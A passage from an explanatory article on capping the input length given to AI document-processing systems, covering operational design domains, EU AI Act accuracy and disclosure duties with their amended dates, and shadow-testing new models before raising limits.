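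The concept of an operational design domain, from automated driving, fits this problem better. It describes the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Before or when the vehicle leaves these conditions, the system must hand control to a driver or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

The document service could define its domain as English contracts of up to 128K tokens, with no more than three drafts of the same contract, questions about payment terms only, and one named version of the model. Software can check the token limit exactly, but it can only estimate whether a file contains conflicting drafts. A rough check for near-identical passages would still be worthwhile, because the tests in each bin cover only the amount of competing text in the test documents.

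### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include ones that assess job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics. The article also says that backup or fail-safe plans can help make a system robust. Such a plan could include handing large inputs to a person.

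According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include the accuracy a deployer can expect and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also include specifications for the input data.

Neither article mentions input length or requires providers to report accuracy separately for each length range. But a provider that has measured 98% accuracy on short documents and 40% on long ones knows of a circumstance that affects accuracy. On a plain reading, stating only the average of 96.1% would not be enough. The articles don't specify how detailed the statement must be. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

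These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

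Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### When a fixed limit wastes capacity

The main objection to operating limits is that models improve faster than companies revise their rules. On the longest MRCR v2 conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored about 60 points higher in September 2026 than GPT-5.4 did in OpenAI's April table. A company that kept a limit set for the older model would be paying for splitting, searching or staff time that it might no longer need. It could also lose accuracy, because full text did better than retrieval in both *SagaScale* and the test with factory manuals.

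This is a strong argument against a permanent limit, but a weaker one against a limit that applies only to a particular model version. Newer models are not better at every task and length, as Opus 4.7 showed, so a company can't raise its limit based on a release announcement alone. A limit that is too low is also easier to notice than one that is too high, because the company sees the cost of the alternative every month, while errors from a high limit may remain hidden until a customer complains.

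A company can keep the delay short by running a new model alongside the existing process. In the document service, people would continue to handle the 100 longest documents each month. The new model would process the same documents, but the company would use its answers only for comparison. If the lower bins have also passed, at least 96 right answers out of 100 would meet the 10% standard, and the company could raise the limit after one month. Meeting a 1% standard would take at least 299 documents without an error, or three months at this volume.
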